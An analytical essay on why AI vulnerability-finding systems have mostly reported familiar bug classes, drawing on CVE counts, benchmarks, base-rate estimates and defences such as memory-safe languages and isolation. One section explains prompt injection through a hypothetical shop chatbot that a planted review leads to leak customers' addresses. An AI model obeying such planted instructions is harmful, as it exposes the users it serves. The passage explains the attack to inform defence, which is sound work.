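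This exploit qualifies as a new technique. The bug belonged to a known class, but nobody had published the method, and it was more reliable than the public exploits. People supplied the bug and the patch, but there is no sign that anyone suggested the plan. Lee is a good witness because he helped build the test and knew the bug well, although Anthropic ran the trials and published his remark.

The case is weaker as evidence of original thinking, because at least two people had already had the idea and decided it would take too much work. The model may have reached it independently, but it differed from them by carrying out the plan. If this is typical, new techniques from AI may often be ones that experts had considered and abandoned.

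In ExploitGym, another test, models sometimes exploit a different flaw from the one they are given. The test covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other projects. A model gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to use the flaw to run its own code and retrieve a hidden flag. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags within the time limit, 157 through the intended flaw and 69 through a different one. Using a different flaw takes initiative but doesn't require a new technique, because that flaw may be just as ordinary as the intended one.

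### Where people may still lead

In a sceptical article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, a cybersecurity researcher at West Virginia University argues that Mythos Preview "did not discover a new kind of weakness" but exposed the limits of how people had searched. The vulnerabilities were often variations on well-understood types, and the model followed the same steps as a human attacker, only much faster. The article wrongly says that the model wrote exploits for 181 different Firefox vulnerabilities, when 181 was the number of successful attempts. Its main conclusion fits the published software bugs, but it doesn't cover HAWK, AES or the lattice algorithm, where the model did more than speed up a familiar search.

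Unit 42 says more specifically that the best human researchers still lead in "creative synthesis, complex exploit chaining and unusual intuition". This deserves some weight, because Unit 42 had a commercial incentive to present NOVA as equal to any human researcher. But it is a general impression, and Unit 42 describes no experiment to support it.

The claim about chaining is the easiest to compare with other evidence. Mythos Preview's browser exploit, which chained four flaws, counts against it, although one impressive chain doesn't show that the model can consistently match the best people. ExploitBench doesn't settle the question either, because it tests what a model can do with one bug at a time.

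Creative synthesis and unusual intuition are harder to measure. The Möbius Bridge looks like a case of both, since a model found it while looking for a new idea in one of the most heavily studied ciphers. Anthropic goes further and says that Claude can do cryptographic research at the level of top experts. The company benefits if people believe this, but the HAWK attack is good evidence for it because the attack runs and recovers keys.

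Judgements of this kind also go out of date quickly. Unit 42 says that when it used AI to search for one narrow type of flaw in 2024, the type on the shop's invoice page, people had to work out most of the strategy in advance. Two years later, its agents could start from a general goal and choose where to look.

### Prompt injection and flaws in AI software

New kinds of flaw still appear, for example in software that contains language models, so a lack of new classes to find doesn't explain why AI systems haven't discovered one.

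Suppose the shop has a chatbot that summarises product reviews and can also look up orders. Someone posts a review telling the chatbot, for example, to include recent customers' addresses in its summary. In this attack, called *prompt injection*, the chatbot receives the shop's instructions and the review as one stretch of text and may follow both.

The known class closest to prompt injection is SQL injection. Quoting the visitor's text safely prevents SQL injection because a database always treats quoted text as data. A language model doesn't reliably follow any equivalent rule, so marking the review as data doesn't remove the flaw. The shop can limit the damage by not letting the chatbot look up orders, but the chatbot would still follow instructions in a review. Prompt injection is therefore a better candidate for a new class than any published flaw found by an AI system, although the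 general idea of data becoming commands is old.

People discovered prompt injection. By 2023, a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, had a CVE number, a year before Big Sleep reported its first SQLite bug. The flaw meant that a manipulated model could write harmful code, which the program then ran. The comparison with AI systems isn't entirely fair, because prompt injection arose from a new kind of software, whereas AI systems have spent much of their time on decades-old operating systems, browsers and file formats.

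The two 2026 studies that drew opposite conclusions from the CWE labels of such software also classified the flaws in other ways.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* also classified 100 of the 295 advisories from its keyword search using a list of ten risks in language-model applications from the security organisation OWASP. Prompt injection applied to 18% of these advisories, and *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more freedom or permissions than is safe, applied to 20%. Supply-chain risk, such as a compromised model or component, was the most common at 44%.

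One advisory describes a flaw in the language-processing package spacy-llm that lets an attacker run code. Its CWE label, code injection, is correct but doesn't show that the attack works through the templates the package uses to write prompts. The study concludes that people need both schemes, one for the faulty code and one for the model's part in the attack.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* applied a much stricter filter. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 pieces of AI software and kept those that an attacker could exploit only by involving a language model. That left 41, or 1.4%. Most flaws in AI software are therefore ordinary ones, which helps to explain why the bugs in a broad collection of advisories look so familiar.

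The researchers sorted the 41 by what the model does in the attack. In 20, the model writes code or an expression that the program runs. In seven it writes a database query, and in another seven it picks a tool or decides how to use it. In the remaining seven, a program displays or interprets the model's output unsafely.

The same study tested whether the flaws were harder to repair, which bears on the remedy test. It ran 20 combinations of repair agent and model on the 41 flaws and on more conventional ones. On average, the success rate was 10.8% lower for the flaws that involve a model, and 16 of the 20 combinations fixed no flaws in at least one category. Most of the patches either stopped the attack or kept the program working, but not both. AI applications often exist to act on a model's output, so a patch that blocks that output can remove the feature along with the flaw.

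That suggests the familiar remedies fit these flaws badly, but it doesn't prove that the flaws need new remedies. The repair agents may have less experience with such software, and developers had already fixed the flaws in the dataset by changing ordinary code.

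## Why have the findings been mostly familiar, and would that hold for stronger systems?

AI systems have reported almost nothing but familiar kinds of bug, even though new kinds still appear, as prompt injection shows. Familiar bugs may be so common that a system rarely comes across anything else. Harnesses, instructions and training data may also steer systems towards them. Systems may have found new kinds that nobody recognised or published, or new kinds may be so rare that nobody should have expected one yet. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they imply different forecasts for more capable systems.

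### Familiar bugs are still plentiful

The US government has long debated whether to disclose the vulnerabilities it finds or keep them for its own use. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, thought the answer depended on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix makes software noticeably safer and may take a weapon away from somebody else. Schneier thought they were plentiful, in which case two countries searching the same program will mostly find different flaws, and fixing one does little to disarm the other.

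The best recent evidence for that view comes from old bugs. Lbath and colleagues studied bugs that were at least ten years old and rated critical or high. From July to October 2026, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month as in 2025, depending on the group of software. The increase suggests that ten years of inspection had left many serious mistakes in this code. While ordinary mistakes like these remain, a system can find serious bugs without finding unusual ones.

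These figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI, because few records name the tool that found the bug. Most of the increase followed the general rise in CVE records, and old bugs' share of the records with known ages rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of those elsewhere.

Finding a familiar bug can also take very little skill. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites use the plugin. In 2026's CVE records, 70% of the credits went to finders who had not been credited before, up from 51% in 2025.

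Older research on whether bugs run out gave mixed results. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. But the OpenBSD decline may have happened more because auditors ran out of ways to look than because few bugs were left. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recalls adding the network code with the faulty comparison to OpenBSD in November 1998, and the mistake went undiscovered until Mythos Preview found it. Calif has since exploited a 37-year-old OpenBSD kernel bug, which is older than OpenBSD itself.

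Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes the opposite view, that "the defects are finite" and defenders can now find them all. Firefox's developers fixed 22 security bugs that Opus 4.6 helped to find, then another 271 from an early version of Mythos Preview. Some other practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code. So far, Lbath and colleagues see no sign that bugs are running out in the code they could date.

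If few bugs remain, separate searchers should find the same ones more often, so the overlap between their findings helps test the two views. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate from before the surge that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which suggests that bugs are plentiful. In 2026, however, three groups reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. Such overlap doesn't necessarily mean bugs are scarce, because similar models may search similar places even when there are many other bugs. In Unit 42's comparison, by contrast, the most productive model found 185 confirmed bugs that no other model found. The answer probably varies by program, with serious bugs becoming scarce in a few heavily searched ones and remaining plentiful in most others.

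The abundance of familiar bugs explains why they dominate the findings, but it doesn't fully explain why unfamiliar ones are missing. A system that reports anything that breaks a security rule should occasionally report an unfamiliar bug among thousands of familiar ones, unless unfamiliar bugs are very rare or something filters them out.

If the findings have been familiar mainly because familiar bugs are plentiful, a stronger system would mostly find more of them, and faster, until few were left in the software it searched. Unfamiliar bugs would then become a larger share of its findings, starting with thoroughly searched programs such as Firefox. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* predicts that vulnerability research will eventually become "harder, rarer, and more specialized again", but describes the timing as unknown.

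### Harnesses and reporting rules favour known kinds

An automated system can confirm only the bugs its tests can detect. This helps explain why memory corruption, which is easy to confirm, made up half of the labels on AI-credited bugs in Verma's count.

The filtering continues after a bug leaves the harness. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a guide from a foundation that supports open-source projects, tells finders that maintainers will give low priority to any report without a working proof of concept. It also expects maintainers to declare some classes of low-quality report out of scope. Both rules are sensible for people with too many reports to read, but they disadvantage anyone reporting an unfamiliar bug, who may have to convince the maintainers that the behaviour is a security problem at all.

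Benchmarks can have the same effect. *SWE-Test* (2026) notes that in CyberGym, a widely used test, an agent must reproduce one particular vulnerability that is already public and gets credit for nothing else. If developers use such scores to decide which models and harnesses to improve, those systems will get better at finding known bugs.

Looser filters have mostly produced a wider range of familiar bugs, which weakens this explanation. Mythos Preview, which had only a paragraph of instructions, found logic flaws as well as memory errors, and those with published details had well-known causes. Memory and calculation errors made up only 4% of NOVA's findings, but the other types that Unit 42 names are just as old. Sanitizers can also detect bugs with new causes, as long as the effect is familiar. Oracles therefore explain the mix of bug types better than they explain the lack of new classes.

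If this explanation is right, a stronger model in the same harness would find harder bugs of the same kinds. The FFmpeg bug fits that prediction. *SWE-Test* notes that fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without detecting the bug, and the model then found it, which an existing sanitizer could confirm. But a better oracle could change what a system finds even if the model stayed the same.

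### Models learn from the human record

Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, who thinks vulnerability research may be the software problem best suited to language models, partly because it is "pattern-driven" and a huge number of the patterns are public. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* predicts that people will do much of the important research by pointing an agent at source code and asking it for zero-days.

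A system that finds bugs well because it has seen many patterns might also be limited to those patterns. In a comment under Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026), a reader responded to Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 looked at past fixes to find similar bugs. The reader complained that such finds were "just instances in existing classes".

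Schneier and David Lie argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models do best on material like their training data, which includes popular open-source projects and browsers, and are probably weaker on industrial controllers, medical devices and old banking software. If so, AI systems succeed mostly on the kinds of software whose bugs people have studied most, where an undescribed class of bug is least likely to remain.

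But human researchers learn from the same public record, and nearly all the bugs they report are familiar too. To show that imitation holds models back, someone would have to compare equal numbers of AI and human discoveries from similar software and find fewer new classes of bug among the AI ones. New classes are too rare for anyone to have made that comparison. Models have also gone beyond the published record in other ways, as Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK shows.

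If imitation were the main limit, a bigger model with the same kind of training would become more skilful but no more original. Training by trial and error could weaken this limit because it rewards any successful attack, whether or not it resembles an old one. But a model would still learn mostly from familiar bugs if those were the easiest way to succeed.

### Some new classes may be unrecognised or secret

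An AI system may already have found the first bug of a new class, and someone may have filed it under an old label. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* reports that most of the flaws whose exploitation involves a language model carried ordinary injection or execution labels, yet the group had on average 35.1% more critical flaws than conventional software did. Someone who looked only at the labels would have no reason to examine these flaws separately.

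Other findings may be secret. Schneier and Lie complained in April 2026 that Anthropic had shown the public "a highlight reel", and much of the rest is still private because maintainers haven't fixed it. By November, maintainers had fixed 464 of 1,871 Anthropic findings that an outside firm had reviewed, and 165 of 3,216 that Anthropic had sent them directly. Attackers have even less reason to publish. According to a 2014 post in the *Dailydave mailing list archives*, people who hunted bugs for fame used to announce them quickly, but stopped sharing once bug-hunting became a paid job.

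However, a company that found a new class of bug would have good reason to announce it, even if it withheld the details. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced cryptographic weaknesses this way. Some outsiders have also seen large sets of bugs before publication. Mozilla's engineers, who had to fix the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities, said they had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

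Whether a human could have found a bug is a different test from whether it belongs to a new class, since human researchers found Spectre, which was a new class. Still, engineers who had come across a strange new cause would probably have mentioned it in an article about whether AI will find entirely new forms of vulnerability. A larger problem with the secrecy explanation is that it can account for any absence of evidence, so it deserves little weight without some positive sign that findings are being withheld.

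If this explanation is right, researchers will recognize new classes of bug in retrospect, when maintainers have published fixes and several odd bugs turn out to share a cause. A stronger system might speed this up by comparing thousands of old reports. If attackers were hiding a new class, the first sign might be a break-in that investigators couldn't trace to any known kind of flaw.

### New classes are rare

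A rough calculation shows how little anyone should have expected from AI so far. By the end of October 2026, the CVE list held 304,028 records published since 2018. About 2,600 of them, or 0.86%, credit an AI system. Suppose that ten new classes of bug arose in that time and that the first example of each was equally likely to be any of the records. The expected number found by AI would be

10 × 0.0086 = 0.09

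and the chance that AI found none of them would be

(1 − 0.0086)¹⁰ = 92%.

Nobody knows how many new classes of bug there are, partly because the count depends on how finely one divides the classes. The table therefore repeats the calculation for larger numbers.

| New classes since 2018 | Expected number found by AI | Chance that AI found none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 92% |
| 50 | 0.43 | 65% |
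| 100 | 0.86 | 42% |
| 350 | 3.0 | 5% |

Finding no new classes of bug would be surprising only if there had been hundreds to find. MITRE's weakness catalogue has just over 900 entries, and many of them split a familiar cause into narrower types, so 350 new classes in under nine years is not plausible.

The calculation treats all the years alike, although almost all the AI-credited records date from 2025 and 2026. No AI system could have found Spectre in 2017. A fairer calculation uses only the first ten months of 2026, when AI was credited with about 2.6% of records. At a steady rate of ten classes in almost nine years, roughly one would have arisen in those ten months, and the chance that AI missed it would be about 97%.

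AI found a larger share of the bugs than the credits show, but even if it had found half of all the bugs in those months, it would still have had a 50% chance of missing the only new class.

The figures are much more precise than the assumption of random discovery behind them. New classes of bug usually come from deliberate research rather than from many routine bug reports. Spectre, for example, came from research into what a processor leaves behind when it discards work, which few people had thought to study. One project like that has a far better chance of finding a new class than the same effort spent looking for more buffer overflows. The random model therefore probably overestimates the chance that AI systems hunting for bugs in bulk will find a new class, and underestimates it for a system with the right research question.

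Snyk's *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* (2026) divides vulnerability research into stages that begin with ideation. It describes parts of the process as solved and predicts that the human researcher's role will move towards the earlier stages. In most of the well-documented AI searches, people had already done the early work by choosing the program and setting the goal of finding vulnerabilities in it. Few of those searches gave a system the time and freedom to look for kinds of mistake that nobody had considered.

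If AI found half of all vulnerabilities by the present methods, and new classes kept appearing at the historical rate, AI would find about one new class every two years under the random model. But that rate partly reflects how few people have the skill and time for the research that uncovers new classes. A stronger system that could run a thousand such projects at once might raise the rate, though past bug counts can't show by how much.

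### Whether a stronger system would find something stranger

The abundance of familiar bugs and the rarity of new classes are enough to explain why the findings have been mostly familiar. Both have direct support, and neither requires AI systems to be incapable of finding a new class. The choice of tools largely explains which familiar bugs the systems find. Imitation may contribute, but the cryptographic attacks make it unlikely that models can only repeat what they have read.

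Those attacks also suggest that what a system finds depends heavily on the goal it is given. Mythos Preview improved the attack on AES only after a researcher insisted on new ideas. Nobody has published a comparable project on software, in which a frontier model spends weeks looking for an undescribed class of bug. Researchers could run one by protecting a program against known classes as well as they can, planting a secret in it, and accepting any method that retrieves the secret. Most attempts would probably find a familiar mistake that the researchers had missed, but a new kind of bug would count equally.

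Mozilla doubts that even future models will find forms of vulnerability that "defy our current comprehension". It argues that software like Firefox is complex only within limits, and that people design it in separate modules so that they can reason about whether each part is correct.

This is a good reason to expect that people will be able to understand whatever AI finds, but a weaker reason to expect no new classes of bug, because a new class can be easy to understand once somebody has explained it. Dividing a program into modules also helps less when the fault is in how separate parts interact, as with the two servers in HTTP request smuggling or the program and the processor in Spectre.

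Mozilla also acknowledges that its argument could fail if AI writes more of the code, because programs may become too complicated for people to follow and their bugs may become more complicated too. Stronger systems would then be searching different software from the code in which today's bugs were found.

### Whether stronger attackers would need new kinds of bug

If familiar kinds of bug are enough to cause serious harm, it may not matter much whether AI can find new kinds. The PHP memory-limit flaw supports this view. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranked it among the most consequential security discoveries by AI, even though PHP's developers had suspected the underlying mistake for years.

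Attackers don't need zero-days, because they can exploit flaws that have already been disclosed. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attributed the rise to the fast use of high-risk exploits rather than a flood of new zero-days. They suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch to work out what the patch fixed than to discover a flaw themselves. Hacktron's agent found the BeyondTrust flaw, and within about a week of its disclosure, six groups of attackers were using it.

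Defenders often leave known flaws open for a long time. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. They also report that AI agents attacked real systems in 2026, sometimes through previously unknown vulnerabilities, but their account does not suggest that the kinds of flaw or the methods were unfamiliar.

Attackers may already have more bugs than they can use, which would give them little reason to pay for research into new classes of bug. The Next Web reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month, but exploitation did not rise to match.

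Provos takes a similar view of defence, according to Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*. He thinks AI discovery changes less than the headlines suggest, because companies already had more vulnerabilities than they could handle and people have understood the real remedy for decades. For most organisations, then, defences against known classes of bug should come first.

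The opposing argument is that the findings so far reflect today's tools and aims. Most published finds come from defenders, who want long lists of bugs that maintainers will accept and fix. An attacker may need only one way in and doesn't need anyone to accept a report. A system that deliberately looked for unexpected kinds of bug could get different results even with the same abilities.

Attackers may also have more reason to look for new kinds of bug as defences improve. An attacker will use familiar bugs while a target still has them. If the target's owners remove those, the attacker has to find a mistake that the owners didn't know to look for, or give up. New classes of bug are therefore most likely to matter for the best-protected targets, such as browsers, cloud systems that keep customers apart, and the sandboxes that AI companies use to contain their own agents.

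Even a long run of familiar bugs can't rule out rare exceptions. Suppose reviewers had read all 2,600 AI-credited records and found a familiar cause in every one. Up to about one in 870 AI-found bugs (three divided by 2,600) could still belong to a new class. A system that found 100,000 bugs could find up to about 115 such bugs, each possibly from a different new class. The true number would probably be much lower, but we couldn't establish that from the record alone.

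The record also goes out of date quickly, and a forecast based on 2025 would have been badly wrong within a year. ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, says that most AI vulnerability reports in 2025 were probably worthless, but that those in 2026 usually point to a real bug. It now doubts that human researchers would do better than AI at reducing the number of vulnerabilities in a program.

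Each argument holds for a different decision. An ordinary company choosing between fixing known flaws and preparing for a class of flaw nobody has described should fix the known flaws. But someone deciding whether a sandbox can hold a much stronger AI system shouldn't be reassured by earlier systems finding only familiar bugs.

### Removing a class or limiting the damage

Defences against a known class work best when they make the mistake impossible, or nearly so, throughout a program. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor describes an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines whose database commands were all open to SQL injection. Gaynor's team wrote a single function that kept visitors' input separate from the command, and moved every database call to it rather than checking the commands one by one. An automatic rule then rejected any new code that bypassed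 the function. The team fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they stayed fixed.

Gaynor works for Anthropic, whose models have contributed to the large number of reports, but the argument doesn't depend on AI. Gaynor says such fixes would work against six of the ten leading causes of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, including the top three.

Memory-safe languages apply the same idea to buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences and called the evidence strong only for memory-safe languages. In the Android platform, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

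But such a defence covers only one class of bug, and only the code that people have converted. Mozilla helped to develop Rust, yet says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++. AI may eventually help, although Lbath and colleagues found that language models had translated only programs of a few thousand lines from C to safe Rust. A language's own foundations can also fail, as the Java decoder flaw showed. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*), so a mistake in its foundations exposes many programs at once.

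Designers who use *isolation* assume that some flaw will get through. They divide a system into compartments and limit what each can reach, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't get everything. Google's Site Isolation, for example, makes Chrome handle different websites in separate processes. Lbath and colleagues report that it covers 94 bugs from 2014 to 2018 that could have let one website access another's data. New reports of such bugs fell from nine to two in six months.

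Google began work on Site Isolation, which puts different websites in separate processes, before anyone outside a few research groups knew about Spectre. That separation also turned out to limit what a malicious web page could read through Spectre. Isolation can therefore help against a class of bug that nobody had described when engineers designed the isolation.

Rewriting the shop's website program in a memory-safe language would remove the user-name overflow and any others like it, but not the invoice flaw. If the shop instead ran the user-name code in a compartment that couldn't access the invoices, an attacker who took over that code through any bug, familiar or not, would still have to find another way to reach the invoices. Isolation wouldn't fix the invoice page, though, because that page needs access to the invoices.

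Compartments are also made of software and hardware, which have their own bugs. Mythos Preview's browser exploit escaped two layers of sandbox. Removing code avoids this problem because it removes every class of bug the code contained. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, researchers left out Linux kernel features that a particular computer didn't need, which removed 50% to 85% of the kernel code that attackers could reach.

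The evidence for defences that work regardless of the type of flaw is weaker than the evidence for memory-safe languages. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for isolation and for code removal as moderate. They rate the evidence for *least privilege* (giving each user and program only the permissions it needs) as weak, because it rests on expert advice and nobody has measured how well the practice works. None of the studies behind these ratings tested a defence against an attacker that uses a language model.
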